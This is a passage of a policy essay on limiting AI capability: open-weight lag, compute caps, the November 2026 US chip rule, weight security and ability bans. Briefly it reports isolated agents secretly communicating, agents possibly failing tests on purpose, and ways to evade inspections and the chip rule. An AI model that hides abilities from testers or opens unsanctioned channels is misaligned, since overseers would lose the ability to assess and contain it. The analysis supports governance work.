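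Epoch AI accounts for this by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if an open-weight model needs a strictly higher estimated score to count as having caught up.

Both figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and none of these methods can include a model that nobody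 outside the company has tested.

Exchange rules probably explain some of the lag. The leading closed developers forbid distillation, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a developer that wants to learn from these models has to break the terms or do more of the work itself. But an analysis by Epoch AI gives other reasons to expect a lag. The leaders have about ten times as much computing power. A developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still have to find out which details mattered, and might then need three months for a new training run. Even with no ban on copying, a small academic team took up to seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

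Companies also change their minds about publishing weights. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 came out, while Alibaba and Meta have shown signs of moving toward them. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the measured lag would start to grow even though no rule had changed and Moonshot was as capable as before.

Amazon's Ergo is some evidence against the idea that sales restrictions cause the lag. Amazon is an American company, so it isn't held back by the limits on selling Claude in China or the controls on chip exports to China. Yet Ergo came out 175 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64. Two models are too few to settle the question, and Amazon may have put less into its model. A ban on distillation may also slow the companies that obey it more than those that don't.

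### When a delay is worth having

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cares about the lag because some skills are dangerous. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block some requests and close accounts. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run a copy without those safeguards, and nobody can recall it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar help.

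AISI found that on narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Barry used different tests, so the two results do not show that the lag has grown again.

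The value of a delay depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose defenders need D months to fix the weaknesses that a new model can exploit, and attackers get a comparable model L months after the defenders do. Systems are then exposed for

max(0, D − L)

months. If the fixes take six months and the lag is four, systems are exposed for two months. Stretching the lag to six would remove the exposure, but stretching it to ten would add nothing for these particular fixes. The benefit also recurs, because defenders get the same head start each time a more capable closed model appears.

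L is the difference between the two arrival dates, so a waiting period for everyone does not help. Defenders would wait as long as attackers and be no better prepared when the wait ended. A useful rule has to let defenders go first. Z.ai tried this in August 2026 by giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking, so the head start seems to have lasted two months at most.

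Some weaknesses appear too late for a head start to help. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the fixed code can become public before users get the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Once attackers have a model that can do this, the remedy is to get updates to users faster.

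### Who stays ahead

While a skill is slow to spread, its owner keeps an advantage. This gap is roughly the leader's rate of improvement multiplied by the delay, so it can grow even if a rule holds the delay constant. The average delay Epoch AI reported, four months, corresponded to 8 points on its capability index, or about two points a month. If the leaders began to improve twice as fast and the delay stayed at four months, the gap would grow to about 16 points.

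A stricter exchange rule can widen the gap between agents and lower their average capability at the same time. Suppose three bookkeeping agents reconcile 90, 60 and 30 accounts an hour, and each gets 10% faster every year through its own practice. An agent that copies the fastest agent's method is five accounts an hour slower than the fastest agent, because the method suits the copier slightly less well.

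| | Best agent | Middle agent | Weakest agent | Average | Gap between best and weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| After a year, anyone may copy | 99 | 94 | 94 | 96 | 5 |
| After a year, only agents above 50 may copy | 99 | 94 | 33 | 75 | 66 |
| After a year, nobody may copy | 99 | 66 | 33 | 66 | 66 |

The best agent reaches 99 whatever the rule. The ban lowers the other two agents' rates by about 30 and 60 accounts an hour, and after ten years it would leave a gap of about 156. The threshold of 50 leaves the least competent agent as far behind as a complete ban would, because it keeps new methods away from that agent. The best agent might also have learned from the other two, in which case a ban would slow it as well.

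Something similar may have happened among American companies. In recent decades, large firms have gained market share and fewer new firms have started up. In *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory* (2021), the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue that a slowdown in the spread of knowledge is an important cause. In their model, two established firms compete in each industry. Each can move ahead by innovating, and the one behind also has some chance of catching up by learning what the leader knows. When that chance falls, more industries end up with one firm clearly in front. The leader then has less reason to innovate because no rival is close behind, and the firm that has fallen far behind has less hope of recovering its investment.

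In 2021, Akcigit and Ates wrote only that slower diffusion "could be a significant driver" of the trends in U.S. business dynamism. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023), they fitted a model to American data, compared several possible causes and concluded that slower diffusion was the dominant one. Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) says that slower diffusion can account for most of the trends.

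The main objection is that nobody observed most of this diffusion directly. The model uses the patterns it is meant to explain to estimate how fast knowledge spreads, so a cause missing from the model could be counted as slower diffusion. Akcigit and Ates offer separate evidence that diffusion has declined. But Lucking and colleagues, who measured how much firms benefit from one another's research, found no sign that this benefit had shrunk by 2015. Both could be right if knowledge still passes easily between firms that use similar technology but less easily from an industry's leader to its direct competitors. Even then, legal restrictions may not be the cause. Laggards may find it harder to learn from leaders because the leaders' methods now depend on data and software that outsiders don't have.

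A rule that makes it harder for AI agents to get skills from the leading agent protects that agent's lead, which may give it less reason to improve. That could slow growth at the top, but it would do so by making one agent dominant, which is itself a danger.

### Separate groups can discover more

Agents that can copy freely tend to work on the same thing, as they did in the experiment by Jha and colleagues. This is a problem when the best solution combines methods that different agents would have developed separately.

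Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested the idea on people in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* (2016). Participants tried to improve solutions step by step in a computer-based task. In fully connected groups everyone could learn from everyone else, while partly connected groups of the same size had more limited contact. People in the fully connected groups copied whoever was most successful, so their solutions soon became alike. The partly connected groups kept a wider range of solutions, and some combined these into complex ones that no fully connected group produced.

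A small example shows why a moderate amount of separation can work best. Six agents are looking for a better way to match payments to invoices. There are two promising lines of work, each needing 60 agent-days, and the best method combines the results of both. If all six can copy one another, they all switch to whichever line is ahead and abandon the other. If they split into separate groups, each group picks a line at random. With n groups, the chance that at least one group follows each line is

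1 − (1/2)^(n−1).

| How the six agents are divided | Chance that both lines survive | Days for a group to finish its line |
|---|---|---|
| One group of six | 0% | 10 |
| Two groups of three | 50% | 20 |
| Three groups of two | 75% | 30 |
| Six agents working alone | 97% | 60 |

More separation between groups preserves more lines of development but slows each one. The groups must also exchange skills eventually, or each will be left with only half of the best method.

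Eleni Nisioti and colleagues found a similar pattern among software agents. *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022) introduced SAPIENS, a system in which agents learn by trial and error and share their experiences with neighbours in a network. In tasks with many possibilities and tempting dead ends, the agents innovated most when their connections changed over time. Sharing helped less when there was a single clear path. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Nisioti and colleagues had language models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to create new ones. Groups with changing connections again did better than fully connected groups.

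Jha and colleagues found that with one of their two models, agents did better when they spread their copying across the whole run, though they did not compare different networks. A delay can therefore have some of the same effect as separating agents, because it gives them time to produce something different before they copy.

The effect should reverse when there is only one good line of work. In the six-agent example, a single group would then finish in 10 days, and splitting it would only duplicate effort. The effect should also reverse when discoveries are so rare that an isolated group would probably find nothing, or when contact resumes too late for anyone to combine the results. Separation helps mainly when nobody can tell agents to search in different places. A company that owned all six agents could assign three to each line and leave them in full contact.

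A regulator who wants to slow capability growth should therefore be careful with partial barriers. The firewalls between sub-markets that *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes would create a structure close to the one in which these groups of people and agents discovered the most. They might well contain a market crash, but on a problem with several promising lines of work, they could raise the highest level that any agent reaches.

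### What happens when simulated markets change their rules

Two simulations from 2026 tested changes to market rules, using language-model agents that make their own decisions. In both, the changes had large effects on prices, trade and effort.

In AI-Work, the simulated job market of Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, an agent spends each round either bidding for jobs or training. In the main experiments, training moves an agent's skill θ, a number between 0 and 1, to

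1 − 0.9(1 − θ).

An agent at 0.50 rises to 0.55 after one round of training and to about 0.60 after two. Agents can also improve by doing jobs.

When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another, prices fell, and agents trained less than under sealed bidding. Paying agents according to the quality of their work, instead of a flat fee, made them train more. So an exchange rule can change how fast agents learn privately, even though it regulates only the terms of their jobs.

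Under the formula, training less often slows an agent's growth without lowering its cap. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent trains in 10% of rounds under sealed bidding and 5% when prices are revealed. If it starts at 0.50 and learns only by training, it reaches 0.83 after 100 rounds with sealed bids and 0.70 with open ones. After 400 rounds, the figures are 0.99 and 0.94. The agent takes twice as long to reach any given level under open bidding, but in both cases it approaches 1, the limit Chiu and colleagues built into the simulation.

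Software agents can do several jobs at once, and AI-Work also found that those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work when the platform let each agent accept more jobs. A greater variety of jobs reduced this concentration, which Chiu and colleagues measured with the Gini coefficient (0 when every agent has an equal share, approaching 1 when one agent has everything). In a market of 100 agents that acted at random, the coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could build reputations in different specialities. If those agents could have copied one another's skills, their specialities might have been harder to defend, though copying a skill does not transfer its owner's reputation.

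In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) simulated a market in which 25 agents hired one another for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. The agents ran on five different models, and each had one of five sets of skills. The trading agents produced 1.58 times as much surplus (the value of the work minus the cost of computing) per completed task as agents that did all their own tasks. Wealth was also more evenly spread among the trading agents, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42.

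Under one rule change, agents were told which model each potential partner ran on. They began to favour partners that ran on their own model, and trade between models fell sharply. Neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved, which would disappoint regulators who expected such openness to make a market more accountable. If skills had been able to spread through trades between models, the rule would have come close to dividing the market into five separate groups.

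Liu and colleagues also tested harsher competition. In the ordinary market, a copy of the richest agent, with the same model and skills, replaced the poorest every six rounds. Under the harsher rule, three agents left every three rounds, six times the ordinary rate. That is up to 24 removals over a 24-round run in a market of 25. Both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell severely. The rule changed several things at once, so the cause is uncertain. Agents may have lost trusted partners, or the market may have lost specialists whose skills it still needed.

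In Diagon, a skill spreads only when the richest agent is copied, because Liu and colleagues made skills private and non-transferable. That choice probably explains part of the benefit from trade. An agent that could copy a data-analysis skill would have less reason to hire the agent that owned it, and agents working alone might have closed some of the gap. Agents in AI-Work also sell their labour, not their skills.

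## Limits that can hold: computing power, isolation and rules on what agents may hold

Liu and colleagues made skills impossible to copy in Diagon, but a regulator cannot do this with real agents. A cap therefore has to restrict the chips that agents run on, the channels that connect them to the outside world, or the abilities and tools they may have.

### A budget of chip-hours

Suppose 1,000 agents have copies of the same skill, and each run takes 2 chip-hours (two hours on one chip, or one hour on two). A shared budget of 500 chip-hours a day allows 250 runs a day. Another thousand copies of the skill would not add any runs, because each run occupies chips that no other run can use at the same time.

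The budget also limits how large a job the agents can finish by a deadline. A job that needs 5,000 chip-hours would take the whole market ten days. The agents could still finish it, so the budget caps how much they do per day more firmly than how hard a job they can eventually complete.

This cap weakens as software improves. The table shows what happens if the chip time needed for each run halves every year.

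| | Chip-hours per run | Runs a day on 500 chip-hours | Budget that would hold runs at 250 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 | 250 | 500 |
| After 1 year | 1 | 500 | 250 |
| After 2 years | 0.5 | 1,000 | 125 |
| After 5 years | 0.06 | 8,000 | 16 |
| After 10 years | 0.002 | 256,000 | 0.5 |

After two years, every agent can use the skill once a day. After ten, the same chips handle about a thousand times as many runs as at the start. A regulator could hold the total at 250 runs a day by halving the computing budget every year, but the whole market would end up sharing half a chip-hour a day, and any job that had not become more efficient at the same rate would no longer fit. The cap would stop loosening once the job reached the minimum amount of computing it must need, but nobody knows how far off that minimum is.

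### How fast the cap would loosen

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined models' test results with the prices of running them between April 2024 and October 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Some of this fall came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, which do not reduce the number of operations a task needs. To isolate the effect of better software, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which sell for close to what they cost to run because any company can offer them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement in software efficiency of about threefold a year.

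Prices fell much faster for advanced abilities. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of achieving a score in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. These figures include the effects of hardware and competition, but they suggest that a limit on computing power may become less effective fastest for the abilities regulators worry about most.

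Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled one estimate of this kind with three from model training and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. The doubling in the table is therefore slightly slower than the best recent estimates.

The computing power needed to train a new model to a given level seems to be falling even faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a steeper fall, with the least computing power that any model has needed to reach each level of capability halving about every two months. The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used, and partly because models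 trained to do well on popular tests can look more efficient than they are.

Even if efficiency grows tenfold a year, a freeze on computing power would slow the leading developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Together, the two rates give these developers the equivalent of about 50 times as much computing power each year, compared with ten times if their stock of chips were fixed.

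A cap on computing power might also slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken it. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), some of the most important advances save far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. Developers who could never make their runs larger would miss those extra savings. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold saving, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware over the same period. An earlier estimate that ignored scale put the decade's saving at 22,000-fold.

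Epoch AI considers this argument suggestive, but notes that the experiments used far smaller training runs than those the argument is meant to explain, and that better training data may account for much of the progress. Developers also already have the most important of these advances, the transformer design behind today's language models, and would keep it under a cap.

### Wider access and higher peaks

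Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same budget buys better performance. Training a model to classify images from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A hobbyist could then afford to train such a model, while a laboratory with $1,000 to spend could train a better one.

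They write performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. A limit on spending restricts only i. A limit on operations is tighter because it also cancels out improvements in chips, but f_a still improves.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 5 million chip-hours of training today. The table shows when three developers with fixed budgets could first train a model with that ability, using the low end of Epoch AI's range and its best guess.

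| Training budget | Efficiency doubles each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million chip-hours | 2.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 100,000 chip-hours | 5.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 chip-hours | 9.0 years | 2.7 years |

If a rule cut the largest budget to 100,000 chip-hours, the ability would first appear 3.3 years later at the slower rate and one year later at the faster one. In general, dividing the largest budget by k delays the ability by log k / log e years, where e is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. So a fixed limit on training only delays the ability, as does a waiting period on the sale of skills, but the training limit delays its first appearance as well as its spread.

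Such a limit also narrows the gap between developers, since the richest can no longer pull ahead by spending more. Without a limit, Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to keep discovering new abilities first, even as older abilities spread. They conclude that governments can address the most severe risks by overseeing those few investors, "at least for a time".

A limit on training doesn't affect a published copy, because someone else has already done the training. Only a limit on the chips that run models still applies to it.

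### When AI does the research

AI now does part of the research that improves efficiency. Tadepalli asks whether this could produce a self-sustaining acceleration even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. In the model, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks must both grow fast enough. If AI learned more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips would only be spread over more work, while efficiency gains alone would leave progress limited by the tasks that only humans could do.

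For efficiency, the test is a ratio. Research staff at leading laboratories has grown by about 0.86 log points a year and efficiency by 0.92, so

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Each doubling of research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If r is above 1, each round of research makes a slightly larger one possible, and progress speeds up. The plausible range for r is 0.45 to 2.52, so we cannot tell from the data whether it is above or below 1. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though the paper warns against reading that share as the probability of an acceleration.

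If either condition fails, progress in the model slows but never stops. The model leaves out the chips that laboratories need for training and experiments. A real limit on computing power would restrict those too, so the result probably understates the effect of such a limit. It is still a reason not to assume that a fixed stock of chips means a fixed level of capability.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

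A government can restrict a company's use of computing power even when the company doesn't own the chips. Chinese developers have used advanced American chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to prevent this kind of remote access from undermining its restrictions on chip exports.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains the rule. Since 19 November, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips has needed a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million,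 where each chip's score is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which stops an operator from splitting a large cluster on paper. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Centres that already serve them have 90 days to obtain a licence.

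The threshold seems to let a company rent smaller amounts from several unconnected centres. That would be awkward for training one large model, which needs chips that can exchange data quickly, but much less so for running many separate agents. Enforcement also depends on what the exporter knows about its customer's customers, and a chain of subsidiaries could hide who they are.

The same rule formally removes the export classification for model weights, which the previous administration created in January 2025 and the current one had already said it would not enforce. American policy now focuses on chips, which companies have to buy or rent, and drops this control on weights, which anyone who has the files can copy.

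A forecast from the AI company Moonshot offers some early evidence of what the rule might achieve. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would still improve, but at most half as fast. The forecast assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule allows small amounts and licensed exceptions.

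Z.ai is already late releasing GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights. One source attributed part of the delay to American companies' improved defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. A better-enforced exchange rule may therefore be slowing at least one developer, despite the earlier failures.

But on 23 November, four days after the chip rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If so, it can do what used to take a model about three or four times its size.

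### Closing every channel

Complete isolation would block gifts and thefts of skills as well as sales, but it would make the agents much less useful. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore let agents reach outside data through approved gateways, and they accept that it may not be possible to fully contain even a single agent. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating with one another.

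Even perfect isolation does not stop agents from learning by themselves, or from one another if they are isolated together. To cap their capability, the operator also has to stop them from storing what they learn, or limit the chips they have for learning.

### Keeping weights in

Isolation can also protect people from a dangerous model. The main task is then to secure the weights, which is hard because every machine that runs the model needs them in a usable form. The owner has to keep the number of such machines small, restrict which staff can reach them, check the software and hardware those machines rely on, guard the buildings and monitor what leaves the network. Employees are also a risk, since some of them need access to do their jobs.

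Large models are easier to contain than skill files because their size makes them slow to copy. If a company limited all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, copying a 4-terabyte model would take 37 days, even using the line's full capacity. The same line could carry about 300,000 tokens of text every second, enough for many customers to still get their answers. The limit would not protect a skill file, because the 7.9-kilobyte reconciliation file would cross the line in about six milliseconds.

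Small risks add up over many sites and years. Suppose a company runs its model at 20 sites, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in any year. The chance of no leak in the first year is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Over five years, it falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

One leak is enough because the copies can multiply. If the police delete 1,023 of 1,024 copies of a model, the remaining copy works as well as ever, and if each holder makes one copy a day, there could be 1,024 again in ten days. Recovering the same share of a stolen sum of money would leave the thieves with almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues call the spread of published weights irreversible.

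As with the wartime secrecy orders, even perfect secrecy would restrict only outsiders, and it could widen the gap between them and the owner.

### Taking an ability away

A developer might comply with a ban on an ability by leaving the relevant material out of training or by training the ability out afterwards. Someone then has to test whether the agent has the ability.

Moonshot did something like this voluntarily in October 2026, before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test dropped from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

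The removal therefore took away 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth. The rest of the gain must have come from something else in the training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model had far more reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success) than the old one, across hundreds of kinds of task. Breaking into a program takes many of the same skills as understanding and repairing one, so a model that becomes a better programmer probably also becomes a better hacker.

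The cut looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Models with similar scores near the top of a test can still differ in ability, and the hardest tasks may be the ones that matter. But to bring the new model back down to 33%, Moonshot would have had to remove much more, perhaps including programming ability that its customers pay for.

### Abilities that tests miss

A rule on what agents may hold works only as well as the test used to enforce it, and it is easier to show that an agent has an ability than to show that it lacks one. In Moll and colleagues' simulated hospital, GPT-5.4 failed almost every unfamiliar task without a skill library but completed most of them with its own library. An inspector who tested the model only without its library would have concluded that it could hardly do the work.

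Rare successes are also easy to miss. If an agent succeeds at a forbidden task in 1% of attempts, an inspector who gives it a hundred attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no success. Someone who runs it ten thousand times and can recognise a success will get about a hundred. An agent that recognises a test might also fail on purpose.

An agent that passes the test could still acquire the missing ability later through practice, a skill file or an adapter, so the inspector has to repeat the test after every change. The owner of a closed model can repeat the test because every copy runs on machines it controls. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough chips can train the missing material back in without telling the developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro still passes four-fifths of the hacking test, so anyone who wanted to restore the rest would start with most of the tested ability already in place.

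These problems make a ban on an ability more like a continuing inspection programme than a one-off requirement. The lifetime quota on skills had the same difficulty, but testing for one dangerous ability at least doesn't require counting everything an agent knows.

### Withholding a tool

It is easier to check whether an agent has a tool than whether it has a skill. A bank knows which customers can make payments. If no bank lets the bookkeeping agent make payments, it cannot move money by itself, no matter how many payment skills it has copied. The finance gate in Donnat's scheme would work this way.

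The agent might still steal someone's login details or find a person to make the payment. Tomašev and colleagues expect some groups of agents to include people who supply abilities the agents lack, so a rule on tools has to cover human go-betweens too. Such a rule works only for tools that somebody controls, such as payments that a bank can refuse. Nobody can withdraw a program that is already on the agent's own machine and needs no outside service.

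### What each kind of rule can cap

The answer depends on whether the aim is to cap one agent's level, the highest level in the population or the gap between agents. A rule that covers only some agents may cap their levels but fail to cap the highest level, and it may widen the gap. The American chip rule, for example, holds back companies in China and leaves American companies free to move further ahead. Some of the drawbacks in the table can be worth accepting to limit a dangerous ability but not to limit bookkeeping.

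| Rule | One agent's level | Highest level in the population | Gap between agents | Condition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rule on price, reciprocity or pace | Delays growth, with no cap unless skills wear out | Little direct effect | Often widens it | Agents deal where an enforcer can see them | Fewer useful trades, and protection for the leader |
| Limit on chips for running agents | Caps the work it does in a day | Caps the work all agents do together | Narrows it if every agent has the same limit | The limit tightens as efficiency improves | Harmless work also gets fewer chips |
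| Limit on computing power for training | Holds down new models for a time | The same, if it covers every developer | Narrows it if it covers everyone, widens it if it exempts the leaders | The limit tightens, and nobody publishes a stronger model | Slower progress on useful abilities |
| Isolation | Caps what it can learn from outside | No cap while the agents inside can still improve | Can widen it between those inside and those outside | No channel leaks, even once | Most of the agent's usefulness |
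| Ban on an ability | Caps that ability | Caps it if the ban covers every agent | Narrows it for that ability if the ban covers every agent | Tests find the ability, and inspectors repeat them after each change | Constant inspection, and damage to related skills |
| Ban on a tool | Caps what it can do with the tool | Caps it if every supplier refuses | Narrows it for that use if every supplier refuses | No stolen access and no human go-between | Honest users lose the tool too |
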